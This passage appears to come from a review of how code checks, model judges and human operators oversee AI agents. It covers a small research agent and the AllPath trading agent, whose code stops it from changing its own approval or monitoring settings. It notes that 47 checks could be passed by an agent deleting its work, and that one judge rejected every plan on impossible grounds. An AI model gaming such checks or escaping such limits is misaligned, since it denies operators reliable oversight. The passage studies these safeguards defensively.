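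Afoud and Wu tested part of this design in 47 runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, on five questions that each required finding four linked facts. In 20 runs without checks, the agent never gave an answer. It either reached the step limit or, when there was no limit, repeated the same tool call until the provider cut it off. With gates and no separate planning stage, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second run on each question exactly repeated the first, so the agent in effect answered four of the five questions correctly.

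The gates may not account for all of the improvement, because the versions with gates also had simple loop controls, one of which refused to repeat an identical tool call. That control alone could have prevented much of the failure. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the gates and the loop controls separately.

In nine cases, a rejection led to a different answer that then passed. Gates produced eight of these corrections and judges produced one. This overstates the difference, since gates ran in three of the five versions of the system and judges in only one. The gates also had clear limits. In one run, when the agent had to identify an Italian navigator, they accepted James Cook because they checked only that the answer was a name of the right type and appeared in a source.

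Enforcement also makes a bad judge's mistakes matter more. One judge reviewed the agent's plans and rejected all five, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two people or places would turn out to be the same, though no plan can guarantee what a search will return. The controller enforced each rejection, so the agent had to work without a plan. This did no harm here because the agent did better without plans anyway.

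The judge made one useful correction, when it caught a placeholder that the agent had submitted instead of an answer and that every gate had let through. Three lines of code were then enough to catch this fault in future. Afoud and Wu recommend using a judge during development, writing gates for the faults it finds repeatedly, and keeping the judge for whatever remains. Developers can then decide gradually which checks go to code, finding out which conditions are mechanical by trying to write the code rather than by asking a model.

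### A trading agent that reviews itself

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) also fixed the division in advance, but gave the difficult judgments to a person. The AllPath agent trades shares at live market prices with simulated money. Every night it reviews the day and can propose changes to its trading strategies.

| What needs checking | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an order is within the limits | Code | It refuses orders that are too large and trades beyond a daily number |
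| Whether a proposed change is consistent | Code | The strategy file must not have changed since the agent drafted the proposal |
| What went well or badly that day | The agent | It has at most 12 rounds of tool use by default, and no tool that places orders or approves anything |
| Whether a strategy makes sense | The operator | A screen shows the proposed change against the current file |

Code also restricts what the agent can change about itself. The agent can rewrite a strategy's reasoning and trading rules, but it can't change the setting that determines whether it needs approval to trade or the one that turns monitoring on. A bad self-review therefore can't give the agent more authority, though it can still produce a bad strategy.

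For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change that the agent proposed in its nightly review. The operator approved four of the six. The other two would have bought more chip shares after their price had risen. Both passed every code check, and the agent had argued for them coherently. The operator rejected them, believing that chip shares rise and fall in cycles and would become cheaper again. That belief wasn't written anywhere the agent could read.

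For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect as soon as they passed the code checks, without the wait for approval, which had been a median of 8.8 hours. The agent made 56 changes, and the checks rejected none. It added 19 trading rules, of which the operator later removed 11, typically about eight days after the agent added them. A removed rule wasn't necessarily a bad one, since the operator sometimes reorganised a strategy for other reasons. Still, dropping the approval step seems to have postponed some of the human review without making it unnecessary.

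The absence of rejections is hard to interpret. The code checked whether a change was well formed, and the agent evidently writes well-formed changes. The limits may still be useful if the agent ever tries to cross one, but we can't tell from these records how well they would work. The study also covers only one system, the operator is one of its authors, and the market changed between the two periods.

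The self-review did find a serious fault. One strategy stored its target holding in a share, 20% of the account, as 0.2, but stored its 12% limit as 12. Since no holding can exceed 1 on that scale, the limit never applied. The agent noticed the mismatch and corrected it with the operator's approval. A program checking that every limit was between 0 and 1 would have found the fault immediately, but nobody had written one because nobody had anticipated the mistake.

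Other faults got past the code, the agent and the approval screens. For several days, four strategies had the status "draft", so no software was checking for the prices at which they should sell, but every page displayed them as normal. Another time, the broker's system reported success but returned no order number, and AllPath recorded trades that had never happened. The operator found both problems by hand. AllPath now displays a warning on any strategy it isn't monitoring and treats a missing order number as an error.

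Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related weakness in their own checks. Their software made small changes to an agent's work to test whether the checks caught them. This exposed 47 checks that passed when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing, so an agent could have passed them by deleting its work. All 47 had already been reviewed and were in use.
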